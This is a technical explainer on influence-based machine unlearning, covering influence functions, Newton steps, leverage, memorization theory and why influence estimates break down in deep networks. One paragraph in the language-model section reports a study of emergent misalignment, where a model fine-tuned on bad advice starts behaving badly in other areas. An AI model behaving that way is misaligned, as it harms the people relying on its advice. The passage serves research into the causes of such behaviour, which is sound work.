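# Uneven and unstable influence of training points in influence-based machine unlearning

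## How can a model forget data by estimating its influence?

Machine unlearning removes the effect of particular training examples from a machine-learning model after training. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), describes the goal as a model that behaves as though it had never seen those examples. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a model can retain traces of that data after it has been deleted from the database. Operators may also want to remove the effect of outdated records or of examples that an attacker planted. Influence-based unlearning methods use derivatives of the training loss to estimate how much each example shaped the model, then adjust the model's parameters to cancel the effect of the examples being removed.

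The *forget set* contains the training points whose effect should be removed, and the *retain set* contains the rest. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is the *retrained model*, which Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, call the gold standard for unlearning. This standard is slightly inexact because training starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order, so two runs on the same retain set produce different models. For this reason, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with ten retrained models.

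Retraining a model without the deleted data would remove that data's influence, but it is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models, and few deletion requests could justify repeating even one such run. The original data may also be unavailable. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, point out that privacy rules may prevent a company from keeping the data long enough to retrain on it, and that a chatbot learning online may not have access to all of its past data.

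One exact method reduces computation by training separate sub-models on separate shards of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only the sub-model whose shard contained the deleted point. The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, changes to as few as 150 points are enough to affect every shard. Approximate methods instead edit the trained model directly.

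### The influence function

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a point $z$, and $N$ for the number of training points. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

The loss $L$ includes any penalty on large parameters. The derivation below follows *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which adapted a tool from 1970s and 1980s statistics to modern machine learning. The derivation assumes that $L$ is smooth and strictly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The slope is zero at that point, $\hat\theta$, so $\nabla L(\hat\theta)=0$.

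Now give one training point $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the slope of the new objective is zero:

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The result is

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)=0,$$

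where $H=\nabla^2L(\hat\theta)$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for the derivative gives the *influence function*:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

The minus sign is there because extra weight on $z$ should move the parameters towards a lower loss on $z$. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They barely move in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because the loss on the other points would rise quickly, but even a small gradient on $z$ moves them a long way in directions where the training loss is flat.

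Each point enters the average with weight $1/N$, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/N$:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

This estimate is a straight-line extrapolation. The derivative is exact only for an infinitesimal change in a point's weight, while deleting the point changes its weight by a small but finite amount. In a convex model with plenty of data, the resulting error hardly matters. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then removed influential points one at a time and retrained. The predicted changes in the loss on a test image closely matched the actual changes.

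The same estimate gives the effect on any other point. By the chain rule, deleting $z$ changes the loss on a point $z'$ by about

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell(z',\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive number means that training on $z$ lowered the model's loss on $z'$, and a negative number means that it raised the loss. Setting $z'=z$ gives *self-influence*, the effect of a point on the model's loss at that point. Under the convexity assumption, self-influence cannot be negative, because removing a training point never makes the model fit that point better.

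For a whole forget set $F$ the first-order effects add up, and the estimated parameter change is

$$\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\sum_{z\in F}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) explains that, because of this additivity, one can compute every point's influence on a test prediction once and then sum the values for whichever set someone wants to delete. This shortcut fails for the loss on the forget set itself, because changing the set changes both the points removed and the points on which the loss is measured.

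### The Newton step

The sum above uses the curvature of the full training loss, to which the forget points still contribute. After deletion only the retain set $R$ shapes the loss, and a more accurate update uses its Hessian instead. The derivation again starts from a zero slope. Let $d$ be the move from $\hat\theta$ to the retrained parameters. The retain set's gradients sum to zero at the retrained parameters, so a first-order expansion around $\hat\theta$ gives

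$$0\approx\sum_{z\in R}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)+\Big[\sum_{z\in R}\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta)\Big]d.$$

At $\hat\theta$ the gradients of all the training points cancel, which means that the retain set's gradients sum to exactly minus the forget set's. Substituting and solving for $d$ yields the *Newton step*:

$$d\approx\Big[\sum_{z\in R}\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta)\Big]^{-1}\sum_{z\in F}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

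Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, based their deletion method for linear classifiers on this update. The method can delete single points or batches, and it adds noise during training to obtain a formal guarantee called certified removal. When the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression, the curvature is the same everywhere, so one step gives exactly the retrained model. With other losses, the curvature changes as the parameters change, so some error remains.

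A model with one parameter shows the difference between the two formulas. Suppose the parameter is an estimate of the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and training minimises squared error. Training on all five points gives 4, and retraining without the 10 would give 2.5. The influence function divides the deleted point's gradient by the curvature of the loss summed over all five points, which moves the estimate only to 2.8. The Newton step uses only the four remaining points for the curvature and gives 2.5. In larger models the Newton step takes more computation because, as Koh and colleagues note, it needs a new inverse Hessian for every forget set, whereas the influence function reuses a single one.

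Neither formula is practical to compute directly. A network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. But both updates need only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, and software can approximate this *inverse-Hessian-vector product* without storing the matrix. The usual method is conjugate gradient, which turns the inversion into a minimisation problem and solves it through repeated products of the Hessian with trial vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient over the data. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies the method to Newton unlearning, where more iterations improve accuracy but require more computation. Koh and Liang also describe a sampling method that uses one random training point per iteration, which they found significantly faster.

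Inverting the Hessian can also cause numerical problems. If the loss is almost flat in some direction, the inverse Hessian multiplies movement in that direction by an enormous factor, and in a network that has not reached a true minimum, the curvature can be negative. The standard remedy is *damping*, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal so that the update uses $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the multiplier for a direction of curvature 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to about 99, while the multiplier for a direction of curvature 1 falls only from 1 to about 0.99. Damping effectively penalizes the distance the parameters move. It also changes the result, and Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* that the damped update is only a surrogate for the move to the retrained model.

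### Why removal is not gradient ascent

A much simpler unlearning method is *gradient ascent*, which raises the model's loss on the forget set by stepping along the forget gradient, $\nabla\ell$ summed over $F$. The Newton step contains the same gradient with the same sign, so the two are easy to confuse. Wu and colleagues derive the local direction of retraining as the forget gradient multiplied by the retain set's inverse Hessian, a factor that gradient ascent omits.

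Ascent therefore has no natural stopping point. In the averaging example, it would correctly push the estimate down from 4, but the squared error at 10 keeps growing as the estimate falls, so ascent would continue past 2.5 and then past zero. The person running it has to choose a step size and when to stop.

With more than one parameter, gradient ascent also gets the direction wrong. Suppose the forget gradient is equally strong along two parameters, and the retain set's curvature is 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Ascent moves both parameters by the same amount, while the Newton step moves the first a hundredth as far as the second. If the two steps raise the forget loss equally (to first order), ascent disturbs the model's behaviour on the retain set about 25 times as much as the Newton step does, under the usual quadratic approximation.

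McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) derive an update direction of the same form from a different objective in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They look for the small update that most raises the forget loss while keeping the change in the model's outputs on the retain set within a fixed limit. With a linear approximation of the forget loss and a quadratic approximation of the output change, the best direction is again an inverse curvature matrix times the forget gradient. So, locally, an update meant to imitate retraining has the same direction as one meant to suppress some outputs while changing the others as little as possible. For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues calculated exactly how much the model's outputs still differ from the retrained model's after an update. A Newton step leaves no difference, while pure gradient ascent leaves a gap whose formula depends on raw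 similarities between inputs and omits the retain set's curvature.

### Two kinds of deletion, and how to test them

The retrained model's behavior depends on which points are deleted. In *random-instance deletion*, the forget set is a random sample of the training data. Wu and colleagues prove that a model trained only on the retain set has the same expected accuracy on the deleted points as on unseen data, because both are new to the model and come from the same population. A model can therefore forget these points and still classify them correctly. The researchers tested this by deleting 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retraining ResNet-18, a standard image network. The retrained models correctly classified 94.75% of the deleted images and 94.35% of the test images.

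Against that benchmark, a low score on the forget set is a sign of damage. In the same experiments, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the deleted images to 20.02%, but it also lowered accuracy on the retained and test images to about 20%. Continuing to train on the retain set left 99.74% of the deleted images correctly classified, which is five points too high. The only visible effect of a successful deletion would be a drop of roughly that size.

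*Class forgetting* removes every example with a given label. A model trained without the label does not learn to predict it, so its accuracy on that class falls to zero. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class of 99.71% before deletion and 0.00% after retraining, averaged over the ten classes. This is the easier task. *CoUn* (2025) found that after the "truck" class was deleted, further training on the retain set alone came close to the retrained model, and attributed this to weaker entanglement between forget and retain data. Zero accuracy on the forgotten class is still weak evidence of success, since a method can reach it by damaging the whole network. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, the UNSIR method brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero but left accuracy on the retained data at 27.55%, compared with 98.74% for a retrained model.

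Forget accuracy is not very informative for random deletion, so *Representation Unlearning* (2026) replaces it there with a *membership inference attack*, which tries to infer from a model's outputs whether a point was in its training data. Such attacks usually use shadow models, which *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes as stand-ins that the attacker trains on other data. Because the attacker knows which points each shadow model trained on, they can learn how a model's outputs differ between training points and other points. To test unlearning, researchers check whether the attack can still distinguish a forgotten point from one the model never saw. If it can, *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) treats the difference as a privacy residue left by the deletion.

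Here too, the retrained model is the standard for comparison. On one attack score, where 0.5 means guessing, Wu and colleagues measured 0.496 for a retrained model and 0.530 for AMUN, which trains the network on slightly altered copies of the forgotten images with wrong labels. A lower score is not automatically better, and an attack can also succeed because unlearning went too far, since a photograph stands out if the model does conspicuously badly on it.

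Averages over the forget set can hide differences between individual points. Models memorise some points far more than others, so an unlearned model can match the retrained model's overall accuracy and still differ from it quite a bit on individual points. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes population-level attacks from attacks on single examples, and *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for testing sample by sample.

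### Two obstacles

Fan and colleagues, whose method weights each forget point by its estimated influence, identify two obstacles to using influence estimates in practice. One is *instability*. The derivation assumes a convex loss and an invertible Hessian, and neither is guaranteed for a deep network. The network's Hessian is huge and can be close to singular, so an estimate may change with the random seed, the damping, the solver or the architecture even when the data stay the same.

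The other is *uneven influence*, which papers call heterogeneous influence. When Fan and colleagues estimated the influence of individual forget points on CIFAR-10, the values varied widely, both for a deleted class and for deleted single images. A small subset of the forget set may account for most of the model's fit to it, while the remaining points add little or duplicate one another. A method that applies the same strength of forgetting to every point then risks forgetting the influential few too weakly, and disturbing parameters that the retain set depends on in order to forget the others.

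## Why do a few training points matter so much more than the rest?

Uneven influence already appears in linear regression, where one can compute the effect of a deletion exactly. Suppose we fit the model $y=\theta x$, a straight line through the origin, to four points at (1, 1) and one at (4, 8). Least squares gives the slope $\sum xy/\sum x^2=36/20=1.8$. The line passes 0.8 above each of the four ordinary points and 0.8 below the far one, so all five residuals (the gaps between observed and fitted values) have the same size, and the loss alone does not distinguish the far point from the others. Yet deleting the far point lowers the slope from 1.8 to 1, which is nineteen times the change from deleting an ordinary point, which raises the slope only to 1.842.

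### Leverage and error

What sets the far point apart is its *leverage*, which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes as a measure of whether a point's input is an outlier among the other inputs. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the inputs, the leverage of point $i$ is

$$h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i.$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ is the Hessian of the squared loss up to a constant, so leverage measures distance using the inverse Hessian. With one input variable, leverage reduces to $x_i^2/\sum x^2$, which is 16/20 = 0.8 for the far point and 1/20 = 0.05 for each of the others. It does not depend on the observed values $y$. Leverages always add up to the number of parameters, here one, so the other points share the remaining 0.2.

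Leverage also determines how wrong the influence function is. For squared error, the gradient at a point is proportional to $x_ie_i$, where $e_i$ is the residual. As in the averaging example, the influence function divides this by the curvature from all the points, $\sum x^2$, and the exact Newton step by the curvature from those that stay, $\sum x^2-x_i^2$, which gives

$$\frac{\text{actual change}}{\text{predicted change}}=\frac{\sum x^2}{\sum x^2-x_i^2}=\frac{1}{1-h_i}.$$

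| | Far point (4, 8) | Each ordinary point (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Leverage | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Change in slope, influence function | −0.16 | +0.04 |
| Change in slope, actual | −0.8 | +0.042 |
| Actual divided by predicted | 5 | 1.05 |

The estimate is about 5% too small for the points that hardly matter and five times too small for the one that matters most. The same factor applies with any number of input variables. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) use it to prove that the influence function can even pick the wrong point as the most influential in a linear regression. In their illustration, removing the point with the highest leverage changes the test prediction most, but a different point has the highest influence score. An estimate can therefore correlate well with the true effects across a dataset and still be wrong about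 the extremes.

The error grows when the question is self-influence. A high-leverage point pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual by the factor $1-h_i$. The line misses the far point by 0.8 when that point is in the training data and by 4 when it is not. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, give the rise in squared error for linear regression:

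$$\text{influence function: }2e_i^2h_i,\qquad\text{exact: }\frac{e_i^2\,h_i(2-h_i)}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

For the far point, the exact rise in loss is 15.36, but the influence function predicts 1.02. A Newton-based estimate, which moves the slope correctly but extrapolates the loss along a straight line, gives 5.12. For an ordinary point, the exact rise is 0.069 and the influence function predicts 0.064. The far point's self-influence is about 222 times an ordinary point's, but the influence function gives a ratio of 16.

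Both factors in the product matter. If the fifth point were at (4, 4), it would still have a leverage of 0.8, but it would lie exactly on the line through the others, so deleting it would not change the line. An ordinary point would need a residual of 15.2 to move the slope by 0.8. Dorseuil and colleagues derive a general formula for regression on random Gaussian data. To first order, leaving a point out raises its expected loss by $2\varepsilon^2\bar h/(n-p)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the point's error relative to the true relationship, $\bar h$ is its leverage relative to the whole population, and $n$ and $p$ are the numbers of training points and parameters. The points with the largest effect therefore have unusual inputs and are hard to predict. The effect of any one point shrinks as the dataset grows.

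Some unevenness would remain even without unusual inputs. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, derived the distribution of influence for inputs that come from a single round Gaussian cloud with about as many dimensions as points. Leverage hardly varies in such data, so the differences in influence come from error. For least squares, the squared size of the parameter change is distributed like a squared normal variable, which implies that the top tenth of the points account for about 44% of the total. The spread narrows as the model's test error falls. In a two-class problem, Cui found many points of low or moderate influence and a tail that decays quickly. The influential points lie, on average, near the boundary between the classes. Real datasets are much clumpier than a Gaussian cloud, and their influence distributions can have heavier tails.

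### Why rare examples must be memorized

In a model that predicts the average of each of several groups, every point in a group of $m$ points has leverage $1/m$. Deleting one point from a group of a thousand barely changes the group's prediction, but the prediction for a group with a single member comes entirely from that member, whose leverage is 1. The model fits this lone point perfectly, so its residual and gradient are zero, and the influence function wrongly predicts that deleting it would change nothing. Dorseuil and colleagues note that leverage reaches 1 in linear regression whenever a point's input is orthogonal to all the others.

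In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) built a theory of deep learning around such lone points to explain why networks fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they classify only 50–80% of new examples correctly. The most accurate models fit noise, even though textbook theory held that good training should avoid doing so.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species photographed from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so their frequencies have a *long tail*. A dataset of $n$ examples will therefore contain many *singletons*, the only examples of their subpopulations. If the model cannot predict a singleton's label from the rest of the data, it can get the label right only by memorizing it.

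How much memorizing an example helps depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation's frequency is around $1/n$, other members will probably appear in future data, and memorizing the example improves predictions for them. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the example is an outlier and memorizing it barely helps. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner can only memorize the useful singletons by memorizing the useless ones too.

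The theory puts a price on refusing to do so. In the simplest case,

$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{singletons misclassified}],$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. A subpopulation of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. Feldman's numerical example uses 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Each singleton the model fails to fit then costs at least $0.47/n$ in expected error. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and a learner that ignores them adds about seven percentage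 points to an error that could be as low as 15% with ten classes.

The same explanation applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled picture belongs to a common subpopulation, similar pictures show what its label should have been, and memorizing the wrong label can do harm. But if the picture is the only training example from its subpopulation, the given label is usually still the best guess, so a good learner memorizes it.

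It is hard to tell how well the theory describes real datasets, because nobody observes the subpopulations or their frequencies directly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports a later information-theoretic proof that near-optimal learners must memorize singletons, but says it is unclear whether such results apply to more typical datasets.

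### Measuring memorization

Feldman's definition of memorization does allow a test. The *memorization score* of a training point is the drop in the probability of classifying it correctly when that point is left out of training:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on }x_i\mid\text{trained with }i]-\Pr[\text{correct on }x_i\mid\text{trained without }i].$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. The score is a form of self-influence, but it is computed by retraining the model, without a Hessian. A picture that the model would classify correctly without training on it scores near 0, and one that it classifies correctly only after training on it scores near 1.

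Measuring the score directly would mean retraining many times without each point, which for 50,000 points takes millions of runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so that they could use every model to estimate the score of every point, whether or not its training set included that point. With 4,000 models, each point is present in about 2,800 training sets and absent from about 1,200. They trained 4,000 models on each of two datasets: MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. They trained another 2,000 on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Their method averages over smaller training sets, so it approximates the score for the full dataset.

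On ImageNet, about 32% of the examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images, or 36%, scored above 0.25. High-scoring images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, while low-scoring ones looked typical of their class. The memorized examples were also useful, since removing the 32% from ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples.

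Feldman and Zhang then asked which test images each memorized example helped. In ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of correctly classifying a particular test image of the same class by at least 0.15. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of these depended that strongly on only one training image. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, and MNIST, whose digits vary much less, had 35. Deleting the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs reduced accuracy on the matching test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, and that drop accounted for nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy. This is what the long-tail theory predicts. A highly influential point may therefore strongly affect predictions on itself and one or two similar examples while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged, so removing it would barely change average test accuracy.

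In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) recomputed the CIFAR-100 memorization scores with a different network and again found two peaks, but they dispute what the score measures. They gave every training image an arbitrary extra label and attached a small classifier to the network to predict it, which can work only if the network's internal features identify individual images. Accuracy on these random labels followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution across images and had almost no correlation with the memorization score (0.08). They conclude that the score measures how unique an example is, or how badly the rest of the data predicts it. This objection matters less for unlearning, because the score estimates the difference that retraining without the point would make. But the network may still have stored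 something specific about an image with a low score.

*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) measures how well the training set covers the surroundings of each CIFAR-100 image and finds that memorization scores tend to be lower where coverage is better. Most images fall into a large cluster with good coverage and low scores. Poor coverage plays much the same role as high leverage in regression, although a network's measure of distance is learned during training.

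The last layer of most networks is linear, so one can compute leverage there directly. Dorseuil and colleagues combined this leverage with error to estimate each training point's influence, then tested whether the estimates identify the points most exposed to a membership inference attack, as determined with 200 shadow models. On CIFAR-10, the 5% of points with the highest influence estimates included 62% of the most exposed 1%, while the 5% with the highest training loss included 54%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 35% and 24%. A random 5% of points would include 5% of the most exposed points on average. Leverage thus adds information that the loss lacks, though the loss did slightly better in one of the eight settings, a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model.

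Last-layer leverage may help to find the influential points, but it can badly understate how much they matter, because the memorizing may happen in earlier layers. To save computation, Feldman and Zhang trained one CIFAR-100 network on all the images, froze everything below the last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25, down from 18,099. The frozen layers had already been trained on every image, including the ones left out later, and had placed the memorized images close to others of their class.

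### How concentrated influence is in language models

Training thousands of large language models to obtain such scores would cost far too much, so the evidence for these models comes mostly from estimates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximate Hessian to estimate influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. For a given prompt and response, they estimated how much one more copy of a training passage would raise the log-probability of the response. They scanned over five million passages and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. For most prompts, the scores followed a power law, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. For three prompts, the fitted curve had a tail so heavy that its standard deviation was infinite.

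In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the prompt. If the scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, that share would be about 7%. Grosse and colleagues call this measure very crude because it ignores negative influence, and they suspect it understates how concentrated influence is.

Even so, no single passage dominated. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. No passage reached that for the eight prompts the researchers plotted, and values above 0.1 were rare. The responses seem to have come from many passages together, unlike the CIFAR-100 pairs, where one training image could decide one prediction. This may be partly because the study measured influence on new responses, not the self-influence of the training passages.

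More recent experiments check such estimates by retraining. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on bad advice in one area starts to behave badly in others. The researchers ranked the training examples by estimated influence, divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained a model on each. Parts with higher scores generally produced more misaligned behaviour, although not at every step up the ranking. The differences between examples were therefore real across the whole ranking, not just at its extremes.

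Influence looks more even in pretraining, at least by one measure. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) defines a passage's influence as how far its gradient update moves the model towards its final parameters. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, passages were sorted into fifths by how hard the text was to predict. Midway through training, the hardest fifth supplied about 25% of the total influence on a rescaled measure, and the easiest about 15%. The shares were closer to equal early and late in training. But averages over a fifth of the data can hide individual passages with extreme influence, and the measure doesn't estimate what would happen if a passage were missing.

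### Duplicates, easy examples and small classes

The product of leverage and error also explains which points have little influence. Suppose the regression had a second copy of the far point at (4, 8). Each copy would have a leverage of 0.44, and deleting one would move the slope by only 0.089, about a ninth of the change from deleting the point when it has no copy. The point would still shape the line, but deleting one copy would have little effect because the other would remain.

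Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their data contained 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 further questions, each with five nearly identical answers that differed by a word or part of a word. They fine-tuned 1,000 models on random halves of the data and compared the loss on each record between models trained with it and models trained without it. Self-influence averaged 1.410 for the unique records and 0.495 for the near-duplicates. But when prompted with the questions, the models reproduced the near-duplicate answers much more closely, with an average similarity score of 0.363 against 0.070 for the unique records.

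The two results are compatible. A model retrained without one copy will still learn the text from the others, so a low self-influence correctly predicts that little will change. But it doesn't measure whether the text can still leak. Natural datasets also contain such cases. Meeus and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 image whose near-duplicate affected the model's prediction for that image as much as the image itself did.

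Easy, common examples get low influence scores because they have many neighbours, which keeps their leverage low, and because a trained model fits them with almost no error, so their gradients nearly vanish. *TAKE* (2026), a method for condensing text datasets, treats the dominance of hard and noisy examples in self-influence scores after training has converged as a bias. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that large subsets of image and text datasets have negligible influence, and proposed skipping them during unlearning.

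A model can memorize an example early in training even if the example has low self-influence. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that image generators memorize common examples before rare ones. This seems to contradict the long-tail theory, but the paper measures when a model memorizes an example, while work on the long-tail theory tests whether the model would do as well without it. A model may memorize a typical picture early and still do as well without it, because hundreds of others resemble it.

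Points in small classes, by contrast, have few neighbours, so each has more leverage and the model has less other evidence from which to predict it. Feldman's theory implies that any limit on memorization will reduce accuracy most for rare groups. Becker and colleagues tested this on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. They suppressed memorization by penalising the network whenever its features allowed the extra classifier to recover the random labels. The network then failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on the larger classes sometimes improved.

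## Why are influence estimates often wrong in deep networks?

In the five-point regression, the Newton step corrected the influence function's error exactly. Deep networks don't satisfy the other assumptions behind both formulas, so even a Newton step can end far from the retrained model. To measure the error, researchers compare an estimate with the *leave-one-out effect*, which is how much the model actually changes when it is retrained without one point.

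### Many equally good solutions

A network's loss is not convex and has many minima. A network with more parameters than training points often has valleys of settings that fit the data equally well, so the result of training depends on the initial settings.

For example, a model with two parameters might predict $a$ for inputs from one group and $b$ for inputs from another. Each group has one training point, with the value 1, and training from $a=b=0$ takes both parameters to 1. If the second group's point is then deleted, retraining from zero leaves $b$ at 0, while continuing to train the existing model leaves $b$ at 1, because nothing in the remaining data changes $b$. Both models fit the remaining data perfectly, but the one that wasn't retrained from zero still predicts the deleted value.

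Researchers call retraining from the initial parameters a *cold start* and retraining from the trained model a *warm start*. The influence function uses only derivatives at the trained parameters, so at best it predicts the result of a warm start. But the standard for unlearning is a model retrained from a cold start.

*Weight decay*, a common penalty on large parameters, can close this gap. Suppose it adds a curvature of 0.001 along $b$, while the deleted point's own loss has a curvature of 1. Training then settles at $b=0.999$, where the point's small remaining gradient balances the penalty's. After the deletion, only the penalty's curvature is left, so the Newton step divides the point's gradient by 0.001 and moves $b$ back to 0. Both kinds of retraining now also end at 0.

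### Unfinished training

Both formulas also assume that the training points' gradients sum to zero at the trained parameters. If training stops early, the gradients don't sum to zero, and retraining without a point also completes the unfinished training. Suppose training in the regression stops at a slope of 1.7 instead of 1.8. Deleting an ordinary point and then training to the end raises the slope by 0.142, but the Newton step predicts a rise of 0.037. The other 0.105 comes from the leftover gradient, and most of it would have appeared if training had continued without any deletion.

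In a large network, this extra training can have a much larger effect than a single point does. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then gave it two more passes through the data without deleting anything. The correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 92.302% of images before the extra passes and 92.336% after, but the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679.

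### Flat directions and damping

Damping is meant to make a nearly singular Hessian safe to invert, but Klochkov and Liu (2024) warn in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* that it may not remove a network's negative curvature. For example, if the curvature in some direction is −0.01, damping of 0.009 leaves it at −0.001, so the update in that direction becomes ten times larger and still points the wrong way.

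Many methods therefore replace the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton matrix*. By the chain rule, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the curvature of the loss as the network's outputs change, and the second from the curvature of the outputs as the parameters change. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first part, which is never negative for standard losses. The second part is negligible when the network fits every training example almost perfectly (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025, *Better Hessians Matter*).

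The Gauss–Newton matrix still needs damping in flat directions, and damping shrinks some points' predicted effects much more than others. In the regression, deleting the far point leaves only the four ordinary points' curvature of 4, and the Newton step is $3.2/4=0.8$. Damping of 4 halves that step to 0.4. Deleting an ordinary point leaves a curvature of 19, so the same damping cuts its predicted effect by only 17%, from 0.042 to 0.035. The error is largest for the far point, which has the most influence, because that point supplied most of the curvature. The problem is more extreme in the two-group model with weight decay, where damping of 0.01 is ten times the remaining curvature. The step moves $b$ only from 0.999 to 0.908, so the model keeps most of the deleted value.

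Damping can also change which points look influential. Suppose one point has a gradient of 1 in a direction of curvature 1, and another has a gradient of 0.2 in a direction of curvature 0.01. Without damping, the second point has four times the self-influence of the first. With damping of 0.1, the first has 2.5 times the self-influence of the second.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured how much such choices matter. They used the *linear datamodeling score*, which is the rank correlation between the actual outputs of models retrained on many random subsets of the data and the outputs that the influence estimates predict. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient. The best settings differed between datasets and models. Estimates taken later in training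 sometimes scored worse, and the researchers leave this as an open question.

Tuning the damping against this score requires retraining hundreds or thousands of models, which unlearning is meant to avoid. The same researchers therefore propose a way to choose the damping without retraining, and it worked well on standard benchmarks. Some estimators are also less sensitive to the damping than others. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), a study of group deletions in small image classifiers, the accuracy of two estimators hardly changed as the damping rose from 0.005 to 0.1, while the accuracy of two others varied more.

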